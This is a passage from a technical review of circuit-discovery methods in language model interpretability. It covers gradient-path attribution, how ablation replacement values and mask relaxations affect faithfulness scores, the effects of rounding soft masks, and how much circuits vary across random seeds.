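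The curved path also lacks the guarantee that the straight one has for a single edge. An exact score on a curved path must weight each gradient by the movement at that point, and the edge score in *EAP-GP* omits this weighting. The algorithm also doesn't ensure that the fifth step lands on the corrupted activation. Zhang and colleagues found that taking more than five steps sometimes made the circuits less faithful, which they attribute to unstable gradients near the corrupted end. The method does find better circuits by their test, but probably not because it computes the same quantity more accurately.

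There is no particular reason to think the bent path stays closer to natural activations either. It follows whatever direction changes the output fastest, and trained directions that change the output efficiently can do so through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how far either path is from natural activations.

### Better scores without a more natural path

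*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports state-of-the-art results on MIB without any interpolation, which suggests that better circuits need not come from more natural paths. The method runs the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, as in attribution patching, and changes only how the gradient passes backwards.

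Their main change concerns attention. Suppose a head gives two positions half its attention each, gives a third almost none, and copies the values 1, 1 and 0 from them. Lowering the attention score of the first position moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Lowering both scores would change it. The gradient for the score of position $j$ is

$$s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

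where $s$ is the share of attention and $g$ is the output's sensitivity to that share. With shares of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and sensitivities of (1, 1, 0), the gradient for the first position is 0. For the backward pass only, Edin and colleagues flatten the shares. At (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the gradient becomes $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.08$, and the position gets some credit.

The method also holds the normalization scale constant and halves gradients where two factors depend on the same input, to avoid counting that input twice. It is designed to estimate the effect of removing several components together, so it can lead the circuit benchmark while giving poor estimates for individual heads. When components were tested one at a time, Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons, with an error of 54.7% against 18.1% on GPT-2's indirect-object task.

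Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, score components without corrupted prompts. They compute gradients on paraphrases of the same prompt, look for directions the gradients share, and rank heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were comparable to or better than those from attribution patching and its variants. However, the test still used corrupted activations.

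Better scores don't show that a path is more natural, because avoiding misleading zero gradients and accounting for interactions both improve circuits, and neither requires realistic intermediate states. The two-run baseline of Hanna and colleagues skips the states between the two prompts and usually does about as well as integrated gradients. This is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that integrated gradients succeed by exploring meaningful states between the prompts.

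A task with real intermediate prompts could separate the explanations. In the later-years task, Hanna and colleagues corrupt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" by changing 1741 to 1701. The same sentence with 1731, 1721 or 1711 is an ordinary prompt, so researchers could average gradients over these runs and compare the resulting circuits with those from an equal number of blended embeddings. They would also need to record gradient sizes along each path. If the real prompts gave better circuits even where their gradients were just as flat, naturalness itself would matter. Small circuits would make the best test, because even attribution patching recovers 96% of the model's performance with 2.5% of the edges.

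## How faithfulness scores depend on the relaxation and the replacement value

Researchers compare circuits using faithfulness scores, which depend on how they run a circuit as well as on which edges it contains. They can run the soft mask or the rounded circuit, choose among several replacement values, and remove single edges or whole components.

A small example shows how much these choices can change a faithfulness score. Suppose a component outputs 1 on the clean prompt and two later components read that output. The first multiplies it by 3, the second leaves it unchanged, and both add the result to the score of the right answer, so the full model scores 4. A search ends with a mask of 0.8 on the edge to the first and 0.4 on the edge to the second, which round to 1 and 0. The table gives the share of the full model's score that remains.

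| What the researcher runs | Replacement value 0 | Replacement value −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft mask | 70% | 40% |
| Rounded circuit, removing edges | 75% | 50% |
| Rounded circuit, removing whole components | 100% | 100% |

The last row is perfect because the component has one edge in the circuit, so keeping the whole component also restores its other edge.

### Five replacement values

Researchers mostly use five kinds of ablation. The table applies each to the earlier toy activation, which is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one. The values for the random prompt and the trained constant are made up.

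| Ablation | Replacement value | Toy value | Blend at $z = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | (0, 0) | (0.7, 0) |
| Mean | The average over many prompts | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.85, 0.15) |
| Resample | The activation from a random prompt of the same task | (0, −1) | (0.7, −0.3) |
| Counterfactual | The activation from the matching corrupted prompt | (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Optimal | A constant trained to do the least damage | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.88, 0.06) |

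Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. The other choices are all meant to disturb the model no more than necessary.

Li and Janson attribute the disturbance to two effects of a replacement. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts information that misleads later layers. It can make the prompt look like a different one, or it can contradict information that other components still carry. Such a contradiction can produce activations that never occurred in training, so spoofing is one way that leaving the natural distribution could lower a score.

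Suppose the full model gives "John" a probability of 0.99 and "Mary" 0.01, and one component determines which name it favors. If an ablation only removes that component's information, the model should give each name 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.64 from the full model. If the replacement carries the signal for "Mary", the probabilities swap and the divergence is 4.50. Most of that divergence comes from the inserted signal, so the score overstates the effect of removing the component.

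Optimal ablation tries to reduce spoofing by choosing the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M(x, a),\, M(x)\right)\right]$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$ and $M(x, a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss. A random replacement's expected loss is an average over the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. Counterfactual ablation falls outside this guarantee because its replacement depends on the prompt, and the corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean one.

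For the median attention head or MLP on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation caused 33% as much loss as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as replacing with zeros. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the loss measured with the older methods.

They then ran the same search, UGS, with four of these replacement values. At 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a KL divergence 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. Resampling does especially badly here because the prompts follow several sentence templates, so a random prompt has different words in nearly every position. On the later-years task, where all prompts share one template, its KL divergence is relatively low.

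The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also looks much worse under the other ablations than under optimal ablation. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has only 29% less loss than theirs, whereas under the other ablations, trained circuits with fewer edges have 84–85% less.

A low loss doesn't prove that a circuit does the whole task by itself, because a trained constant can supply whatever is the same on every prompt, such as a push towards names in general, though it can't carry information about a particular prompt. Li and Janson use one constant per component rather than one per edge, partly because separate constants might add computing capacity to the model.

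### What the endpoint does to a blend

Each blend mixes the clean activation with a replacement value, so the same mask value can have a different effect under each ablation. Suppose a component adds 1 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt. At $z = 0.5$, blending with zero halves the component's signal for "John", so it contributes 0.5. Blending with the corrupted value combines equal signals for both names, which cancel in the logit difference, so the component contributes 0.

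With a constant endpoint, a blend also keeps all the information in the clean activation at any $z$ above 0. Given $0.1 \times \text{clean} + 0.9 \times \text{constant}$, a later layer could in principle recover the clean activation by subtracting the constant part and multiplying by 10. Lowering $z$ to any value above 0 only shrinks the clean signal relative to everything around it. With a counterfactual endpoint, lowering $z$ also adds a competing signal, so spoofing plays a larger role.

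Even the best constant depends on the mask. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, later layers square that output, and the loss is the squared error. The best constant is 1.41 for full removal, but about 1.80 for an even blend of the component's output and the constant. Li and Janson noticed this problem, so they update a component's constant only along edges whose mask is exactly 0. Before the final evaluation, they discard the constants from the search and train new ones for the finished circuit.

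*MIB* trains a constant for each component before the search and then keeps it fixed. This is simpler, but the best constant when only one component is missing may not be the best when thousands of edges are missing.

### No best circuit without an ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how choices like these affect a circuit's score, and covered more of them than Zhang and Nanda had. They list six choices that define an ablation:

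- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to replace nodes, edges or entire paths
- what value to use as the replacement
- which token positions to change
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

Miller and colleagues then varied the test on the indirect-object circuit, which had been found by hand. Wang and colleagues had reported that this circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference when mean ablation replaces whole components at specific token positions. Resampling activations from corrupted prompts with three different names gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Replacing activations at every token position also lowered the scores. Using more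 prompts to compute the averages raised the scores.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 67%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 125%. On the real circuit, averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores, and a few individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

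These results show that scores are sensitive, but GPT-2 has no agreed true circuit to compare them with. Miller and colleagues therefore used two tiny transformers compiled from programs. One outputs, at each position, the share of earlier characters that are "x". One of its attention heads uses an edge from the input only to get each character's position. Positions are the same for every input of the same length, so the edge appears unnecessary under resampling, which puts back the same information, but becomes essential when zeros replace that information.

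Conmy and colleagues searched for the circuit using resampling but defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, and none of their three search methods recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resampling and applied all three methods to edges. Every method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task". Researchers should replace activations with zeros if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and with averages if they want only the choice between names.

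Later work on larger models also found that circuits can depend heavily on the ablation used to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used resampling to find circuits in five Pythia models for a copying task, continuing a sequence of words the model has already seen. In the four larger models, the circuits had average accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96. With averages as replacements, accuracy across all five models was 0.14 to 0.68, and with zeros, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance.

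*Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. It used corrupted activations to find circuits for completing Python documentation. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Sensitivity to the replacement value seems to grow with the share of edges removed, so it would be worst for the small circuits that researchers want.

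Some results depend less on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for GPT-2 Small's backup heads, which take over when the usual heads are missing. Its method ranks heads by their effect when other heads are already absent, and its AUROC stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 whether the replacement values were zeros, averages, resampled values or random noise. Ranking heads by removing one at a time gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.75. In this case, how the heads were ranked mattered more than the replacement value, but the test ranks single heads and doesn't measure the faithfulness of a whole circuit.

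### Edges or whole components

The faithfulness score of a circuit made of edges can also reflect connections outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of running such a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, as in the last row of the opening example.

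The comparison used the edges that the search selected in all five versions of the copying task, which differed in word frequency. This shared core had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at the source level. The gap between the two levels grew from 0.22 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.85 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The gap is unusually large, though, because the core is deliberately incomplete. The full circuits in the largest model already had an edge-level accuracy of 0.88, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 0.12. The main danger is that source-level evaluation can make a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

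Finer evaluation can raise the score as well as lower it. When Miller and colleagues removed edges rather than whole components from the indirect-object model, the score rose, and its median was well over 100% when they tested only the circuit's own token positions. Removing edges cuts more connections, but some of those connections may reduce the logit difference. Unlike accuracy, the logit-difference score can exceed 100%, so the same change in detail can have opposite effects on the two measures.

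### Misranking circuits of the same size

If every change of method raised or lowered all scores together, researchers could still use the scores to choose the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether scores can be used this way. They ran four search methods with 30 random seeds each on 14 tasks, extracted circuits of a fixed size for each task, and compared pairs that the same search method had found.

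For each pair of circuits, they calculated faithfulness as KL divergence on 100 prompts. They tested behaviour on another 100 prompts by measuring how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for the later-years task, a year that was late enough. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the behaviour test. The behaviour test always used resampling, while the faithfulness test used resampling, averages or zeros.

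The table shows misranking rates on the four tasks with ordinary pretrained models. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in behaviour, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
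| Trained mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The results in the resampling column are probably better than they look. The behaviour measure on the indirect-object task uses three runs for each of 100 prompts, so a 1-point difference is only three answers. Because the losses are so small, many of the pairs may be near-ties whose order would change with a different set of prompts.

The other two columns partly measure disagreement between ablations. Circuits in every column are judged by their behaviour under resampling, so one that works well with zeros but badly with resampled values counts as worse. This shows that changing only the replacement value can change how the same circuits rank, but not that resampling is the right standard.

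The effect is clearest in a separate experiment that used no search. Geng and colleagues made alternatives to known circuits by swapping some of their parts for others. On the later-years task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. Under zero ablation, choosing the wrong circuit meant an average loss of 25.5 points.

They attribute misranking to what they call context distortion, in which the parts that remain in a circuit receive altered inputs. One circuit may perform better on those inputs than another without being closer to the model's own mechanism. To test this, they chose 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, then restored the full model's values on some of the removed edges. For 96 of the pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both sets.

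The search had up to 50 attempts per pair, and some attempts restored 80% of the available groups of edges, which leaves little of the ablation in place. Restoring about 5% of the groups was enough in 60 cases, which is a stronger result. It would help to know how often the same search could reverse a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored values may give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself, and that matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism.

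### Does the relaxation matter as much?

The evidence that the replacement value matters is strong, because several studies changed it while keeping the circuit or the search method fixed. The evidence about the relaxation is much weaker. No study of circuit discovery seems to have varied the relaxation alone and scored each mask both before and after rounding. Geng and colleagues scored only binary circuits, including those from trained masks.

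Li and Janson come closest to testing the effect of the relaxation by comparing UGS with hard concrete sampling. UGS found better circuits under all four replacement values, so how a search samples its fractions can affect which circuit it finds. But the two methods also process gradients differently, and both round their masks before scoring.

In the related area of weight pruning, *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) isolates the effect of the relaxation more cleanly. It trains masks to remove half of a language model's weights, two from every group of four. One version uses soft masks during training. The other uses binary masks in the forward pass and soft ones for the gradient, much as DiscoGP does. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the soft version reached a perplexity of 21.27 and the binary version 30.58 (lower is better). On the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 19.37 and 23.57. A removed weight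 is always zero, so the replacement value can't explain the difference. This shows that the relaxation can matter, at least for pruning weights.

*RESCUE* (2026) instead uses binary masks in the forward pass when searching for units that cause a model's errors, because rounding only at the end could create a mismatch between the trained mask and the extracted circuit. This explains the design but does not measure the mismatch.

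Two other results suggest that the relaxation matters less. In Miller and colleagues' compiled transformers, ACDC, which never uses fractions, and a method that trains soft masks both recovered the true circuit perfectly once the ablation matched. But these networks have few interactions between components, so they are a weak test of what blending does. Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition gave similar losses with fractional and rounded masks, but those masks scaled weights towards zero, so the result may not apply to blends of clean and corrupted activations.

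An experiment that compares the two influences directly could work as follows:

1. Fix the model, task, prompts, loss, number of edges and training budget.
2. Train masks with four relaxations: hard concrete sampling, UGS, a plain sigmoid, and binary masks with a substitute gradient.
3. Repeat each with four replacement values: zero, mean, counterfactual and optimal. With five random seeds, this makes 80 training runs.
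4. Score every soft mask at the edge level, round it to the fixed number of edges, and score it again. For optimal ablation, retrain the constants after rounding.
5. Score every rounded circuit under all four replacement values, including the three that its search didn't use.

Raw losses under different ablations aren't on the same scale, so researchers would need to divide each one by the loss of random circuits of the same size under the same ablation. They could then compare how much the scores vary across relaxations, replacement values and seeds. If changing the relaxation changes the rounded scores no more than changing the seed does, the choice of relaxation has little effect on the final circuit. If the soft scores vary much more than the rounded ones, the relaxation mainly affects the score during training.

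## Whether rounding a soft mask keeps what it implied

A soft mask can reproduce the full model exactly and still round to an empty circuit. Suppose a search uses zero ablation, so that each mask simply multiplies its edge's contribution, and every edge into some component ends up with a mask of 0.1. The component then receives a tenth of its usual input. Many language models apply root-mean-square normalization before each component, which divides the input by

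$$\text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2}$$

If two edges contribute (1, 2) and (2, 2), their sum is (3, 4), with an RMS of 3.54, and the normalized input is (0.85, 1.13). With both masks at 0.1, the sum is (0.3, 0.4), with an RMS of 0.354, and the normalized input is again (0.85, 1.13). The component behaves as it does in the full model, but a threshold of 0.5 deletes both edges and leaves it with no input.

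The same thing can happen to a whole network. If every edge has a mask of 0.1, every component computes its usual output, and the last normalization cancels the factor again before the model scores the next word. The KL divergence from the full model is 0, but a penalty on the sum of the masks has fallen by 90%, which pushes the search toward these masks. GPT-2's normalization also subtracts the mean, but that doesn't affect the argument.

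Blending with corrupted activations generally prevents normalization from cancelling a uniform mask value. With every mask at 0.1, the input is 0.1 × clean + 0.9 × corrupted. For a clean input of (1, 0) and a corrupted one of (0, 1), that gives (0.1, 0.9), which points 84 degrees from the clean input and 6 degrees from the corrupted one. Normalization can restore the length of this vector but not its direction. The factor of 0.1 would cancel only if the corrupted input were zero or pointed the same way as the clean one, which is unlikely where the two prompts have different correct answers.

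Rounding can still cause a milder mismatch. Suppose a component favours "John" by 4 on the clean prompt and "Mary" by 1 on the corrupted one. At a mask of 0.4, it favours "John" by 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the model still answers correctly. Rounding the mask to 0 makes it favour "Mary" by 1. A loss based on accuracy would not reveal the problem until after rounding, whereas the KL divergence would at least reflect the weaker signal.

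*SafeSeek* has two ingredients of the loophole, masks that multiply and a penalty on their sum. Like DiscoGP, it uses only binary masks in the forward pass, which avoids the danger. It justifies this choice by arguing that thresholding afterwards would make training inconsistent with testing.

### Edge Pruning's scores after rounding

The published results for Edge Pruning are all for rounded circuits, because Bhaskar and colleagues define the circuit as the thresholded mask. The table shows the KL divergence, on prompts that follow 30 sentence templates, of indirect-object circuits that keep 3.4% of GPT-2 Small's edges.

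| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | too slow to run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Choosing between the two names at random would score 0.69, so Edge Pruning's circuits are the only ones here that beat a coin toss.

Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from programs, one that computes the share of "x" characters and one that reverses a list. These runs used zero ablation, which matches how the correct circuit is defined and so avoids the mismatch that Miller and colleagues found in earlier tests. For the list-reversing program, it was easy to set the sparsity penalty too weak or too strong until Bhaskar and colleagues lengthened the training.

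Their largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with 3.9 million edges, on expressions such as "(True and False) or True". With only instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. With three worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits share 653 edges, and those edges alone still scored 72.5% with instructions and 68.25% with worked examples.

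Bhaskar and colleagues compared four rounded circuits with the full model by removing each circuit edge in turn, once from the circuit and once from the model. The edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, in nearly the same proportion. Some edges mattered a little to the circuit but not at all to the model, perhaps because the circuit lacks the model's backup components.

All this is good evidence that the search works, but not that the soft states along the way were natural. Because Bhaskar and colleagues don't report the soft masks' scores, we also can't tell how much rounding changed them. A rounded mask with a KL divergence of 0.25 could have come from a soft mask at 0.05, in which case rounding did considerable damage, or from one at 0.40, in which case rounding helped.

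Rounding may change the network only modestly. Hard concrete draws include many exact 0s and 1s by the end of training, so the loss already covers networks close to the rounded one. But the rounding threshold usually fell anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and in earlier tests hard concrete sampling left many parameters undecided. Some rounding decisions also affect far more of the network than others. The node-pruning method of Haider and colleagues switches off every neuron in an MLP when the MLP's own mask rounds to 0, which in GPT-2 Small means 3,072 neurons at once.

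### Sharpening the mask during training

Continuous sparsification tries to do the rounding gradually, while the other masks can still adapt. Each mask is a deterministic function of a trainable parameter $s$:

$$m = \text{sigmoid}(\beta s)$$

Training uses no random noise. It begins with a small $\beta$, which makes the masks soft, and raises it steadily. As $\beta$ grows, the sigmoid approaches a step function, and the final mask is 1 if $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) applied this method to the weights of frozen models, starting every $s$ at 0 and ending with $\beta = 200$.

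| $s$ | Mask at $\beta = 1$ | Mask at $\beta = 10$ | Mask at $\beta = 200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Only parameters very close to 0 still have fractional masks at the end, so rounding changes little. But decisions also become hard to reverse. The slope of the mask with respect to $s$ is $\beta m(1 - m)$. At $s = 0.1$, it falls from about 2 at $\beta = 10$ to less than a millionth at $\beta = 200$, so an edge that lands on the wrong side of 0 early on may stay there.

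Sharpening alone doesn't remove the normalization loophole either. If every mask equals 0.1 at $\beta = 1$, every mask equals 0.012 at $\beta = 2$, and normalization cancels that factor just as well. The cancellation eventually fails, and the loss rises, when the input shrinks to about the size of the small constant that normalization layers add to avoid dividing by zero.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) applied the method to activations instead of weights in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten string operations, such as reversing a sequence or swapping its first and last symbols, and searched for the neurons that each operation needs. Their masks blend each neuron's activation with its average or with zero. When they used averages, the binary circuits for the six operations on single strings all scored above 0.94 for faithfulness, where 1 means the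 circuit's output distribution matches the model's. On four compiled programs, the method found exactly the right neurons.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, used continuous sparsification on a much larger model. It placed sparse autoencoders at four points in the residual stream and trained a mask over their features, replacing removed features with averages. One circuit with fewer than 20 features recovered 95% of the model's logit difference. On a task about looking up names in a Python dictionary, integrated gradients never recovered half. Across ten masks trained with different sparsity penalties, the smaller circuits were almost perfectly nested within the larger ones. This consistency is encouraging, but a search without random noise may also make the same errors in every run.

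The dictionary circuit passed a test that doesn't involve masks. The circuit suggested that the model decides whether a name is a key by checking whether the name appears twice in the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value but not a key, so looking it up should produce an error. The unmodified model gave the first digit of an age a probability of 66% and the error message only 8%. The binary circuit correctly predicted this mistake, which is some evidence that it describes the full model, regardless of how the search found it.

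### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Rounding affects edges differently depending on how they combine. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues group the edges entering a component into three kinds of gate. At an AND gate, the component has its effect only if all the edges are present. At an OR gate, any one edge is enough. At an ADDER gate, each edge contributes separately.

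The gates a search recovers depend on whether it starts from the clean or the corrupted run. Most searches use noising, which starts from the clean run and corrupts edges. Corrupting one edge of an AND gate destroys the effect, so the search keeps them all. Corrupting one edge of an OR gate changes nothing as long as another remains, so the sparsity penalty leaves only one. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores clean activations. The pattern then reverses, because restoring any edge of an OR gate has an effect, while restoring only one edge of an AND gate has none.

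| Trained masks | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | all edges | some edges | all edges |
| Denoising | some edges | all edges | all edges |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. They tested these labels on GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task with ACDC, attribution patching and Edge Pruning. Removing two edges of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, removing one edge of an OR gate did little, and removing two edges of an ADDER gate did much more than removing one. The labels are only reliable if the two searches find circuits of about the same size, since otherwise some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group.

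The missing OR edges are not a rounding error. ACDC, which never uses fractions, has the same weakness, and it comes from asking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output. But OR gates can also make rounding fail badly. Suppose any one of three edges is enough, and the output is

$$\min(1,\; z_1 + z_2 + z_3)$$

With all three masks at 0.34, the output is 1, as in the full model. The masks add up to 1.02, so a penalty on their sum is almost the same as for keeping one edge whole. Rounding at a threshold of 0.5 removes all three edges, and the output drops to 0. At AND gates, rounding can instead raise the output, as in the earlier example where a blended output of 0.2 became 1. At ADDER gates, rounding errors may cancel. For example, masks of 0.6 and 0.4 on two equal edges round to 1 and 0, which leaves the total unchanged.

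### Measuring the gap in logic networks

The best direct comparison of soft and rounded performance comes from outside circuit discovery, in differentiable logic gate networks that classify images. Each neuron in such a network takes two inputs. During training, it outputs a weighted mixture of all 16 possible logical functions of those inputs, such as AND and OR. After training, it keeps only the function with the largest weight.

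*Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) tested the same networks before and after this step. The table gives accuracy on test images, averaged over five runs of a six-layer network.

| Images | Soft | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.33% | 98.16% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 90.37% | 90.00% |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 23.86% | 23.10% |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 52.04% | 50.72% |

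These losses are small, from 0.17 to 1.3 percentage points. The gap was wider in deeper networks and took longer to close. In a twelve-layer network trained for 48 hours, about half of the neurons had not converged to a single function.

Yousefi and colleagues added random noise to the weights and used the straight-through estimator, so that each neuron applied a single function in the forward pass. Together, these changes cut the gap by 98% and left no neurons unsettled. Noise alone reduced the gap less. DiscoGP uses the same combination of noise and straight-through estimation for circuits.

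Yousefi and colleagues explain the benefit of noise by showing that, with noise scaled by $1/\tau$, the average loss is approximately

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\pi^2}{12\tau^2} \times \text{curvature}$$

where the curvature is the sum of the loss's second derivatives. Training on noisy weights therefore favours flat regions, where a change such as rounding does less harm. The approximation is accurate for large $\tau$, though, and their experiments mostly used values of 1 or less, so it works better as an intuition than as a proof.

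*Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead rounds one layer at a time. Once the first layer settles, the researchers fix its functions and continue training the rest, so later layers learn from inputs that are already binary. The gap shrank as they rounded more layers this way. Rounding every layer during training did not give the best final accuracy, probably because it left the network too little freedom to keep learning. A circuit search could likewise round the edges into early layers first.

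Some of the gap comes from the rounding rule and not from unsettled neurons. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, describe a neuron with weights of 0.4 on "copy A", 0.3 on "copy B" and 0.3 on "A or B":

| A, B | Copy A (0.4) | Copy B (0.3) | A or B (0.3) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
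| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture behaves most like "A or B", but "copy A" has the largest weight, so rounding selects "copy A" and changes the output from 1 to 0 when A is 0 and B is 1. Because the three options overlap, their individual weights don't show their combined effect. Rüttgers and colleagues solve this by training the four outputs directly, one for each pair of inputs. Rounding outputs of 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 to the nearest whole number gives 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is "A or B". In a convolutional network five times the usual depth, training the outputs directly gave over 1.3 times the accuracy of the old method after rounding, although the old method was only a few percentage points behind before rounding.

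Rounding causes a similar problem for edges that carry the same signal. Each of the three OR edges at 0.34 looks dispensable on its own, but together they have the effect of one whole edge. A rounding rule based on the combined effect of a group of edges could keep one of them.

But the size of the gap in logic networks shouldn't carry over to circuits. A logic network is trained from scratch, so its neurons can adjust to one another, whereas a circuit search can only choose among the connections of a frozen model. A logic neuron's 16 weights must add up to 1, and rounding always leaves one function in place. Circuit masks have no such constraint, and the sparsity penalty pushes nearly all of them towards removal. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than KL divergence, because a model's probabilities can change a lot without changing its top answer.

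### Different circuits from different random draws

Even if rounding changes nothing, another run of the same search may produce a different mask. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits had almost the same size and faithfulness every time. For most pairs of circuits, the edges in both made up 50% to 70% of the edges in at least one, so two circuits of equal size shared about two thirds to four fifths of their edges.

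*All Circuits Lead to Rome* found much less agreement. Chen, Jin and colleagues trained 20 circuits from different random starts without penalizing overlap, in addition to the two nearly separate indirect-object circuits described earlier. They also varied the conditions for Edge Pruning and ACDC. ACDC has no randomness, so they changed the order in which it tests the attention heads within a layer.

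| Search on the indirect-object task | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, zero ablation | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | 499 | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |
| ACDC, corrupted activations | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |

Adding more runs can only shrink the shared core, so the fairest comparison is between the two Edge Pruning rows. With the KL divergence, 45% of an average circuit's edges appeared in every run, compared with 11% for a loss that only rewards the right name. Matching the model's probabilities for every word apparently leaves less freedom in which edges to keep than picking the right name from two. Chen, Jin and colleagues suspect that the extra edges preserve the overall output and have little to do with the task. Researchers who want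 to explain what the model actually does may see those edges as an advantage.

The twenty DiscoGP circuits have only 20 edges in common, but they overlap more than random circuits would. Twenty random circuits of the same size would together cover about 15,000 of the model's edges, more than twice as many as the DiscoGP circuits did. Each edge in the DiscoGP circuits appeared in three of them on average. The search clearly selects some parts of the model more often than others, but it can combine them in many ways.

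Soft masks don't explain this variety, since DiscoGP and ACDC run only binary circuits. Mask training can also be very repeatable. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) trained pairs of masks on the weights of a small image classifier, and the weights kept by both masks made up 93% of those kept by either. The paper noted that redundant weights would lower this figure, even for a perfectly stable method. Language models seem to have plenty of redundancy, likely including OR gates, where the edge that survives may depend on the random draw.

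Overlap alone doesn't show whether two circuits are different explanations or whether they are equally good. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier evidence that moderate overlap doesn't predict faithfulness. Rounding a few edges wrongly could therefore ruin a circuit, while replacing most of its edges might leave its score intact.

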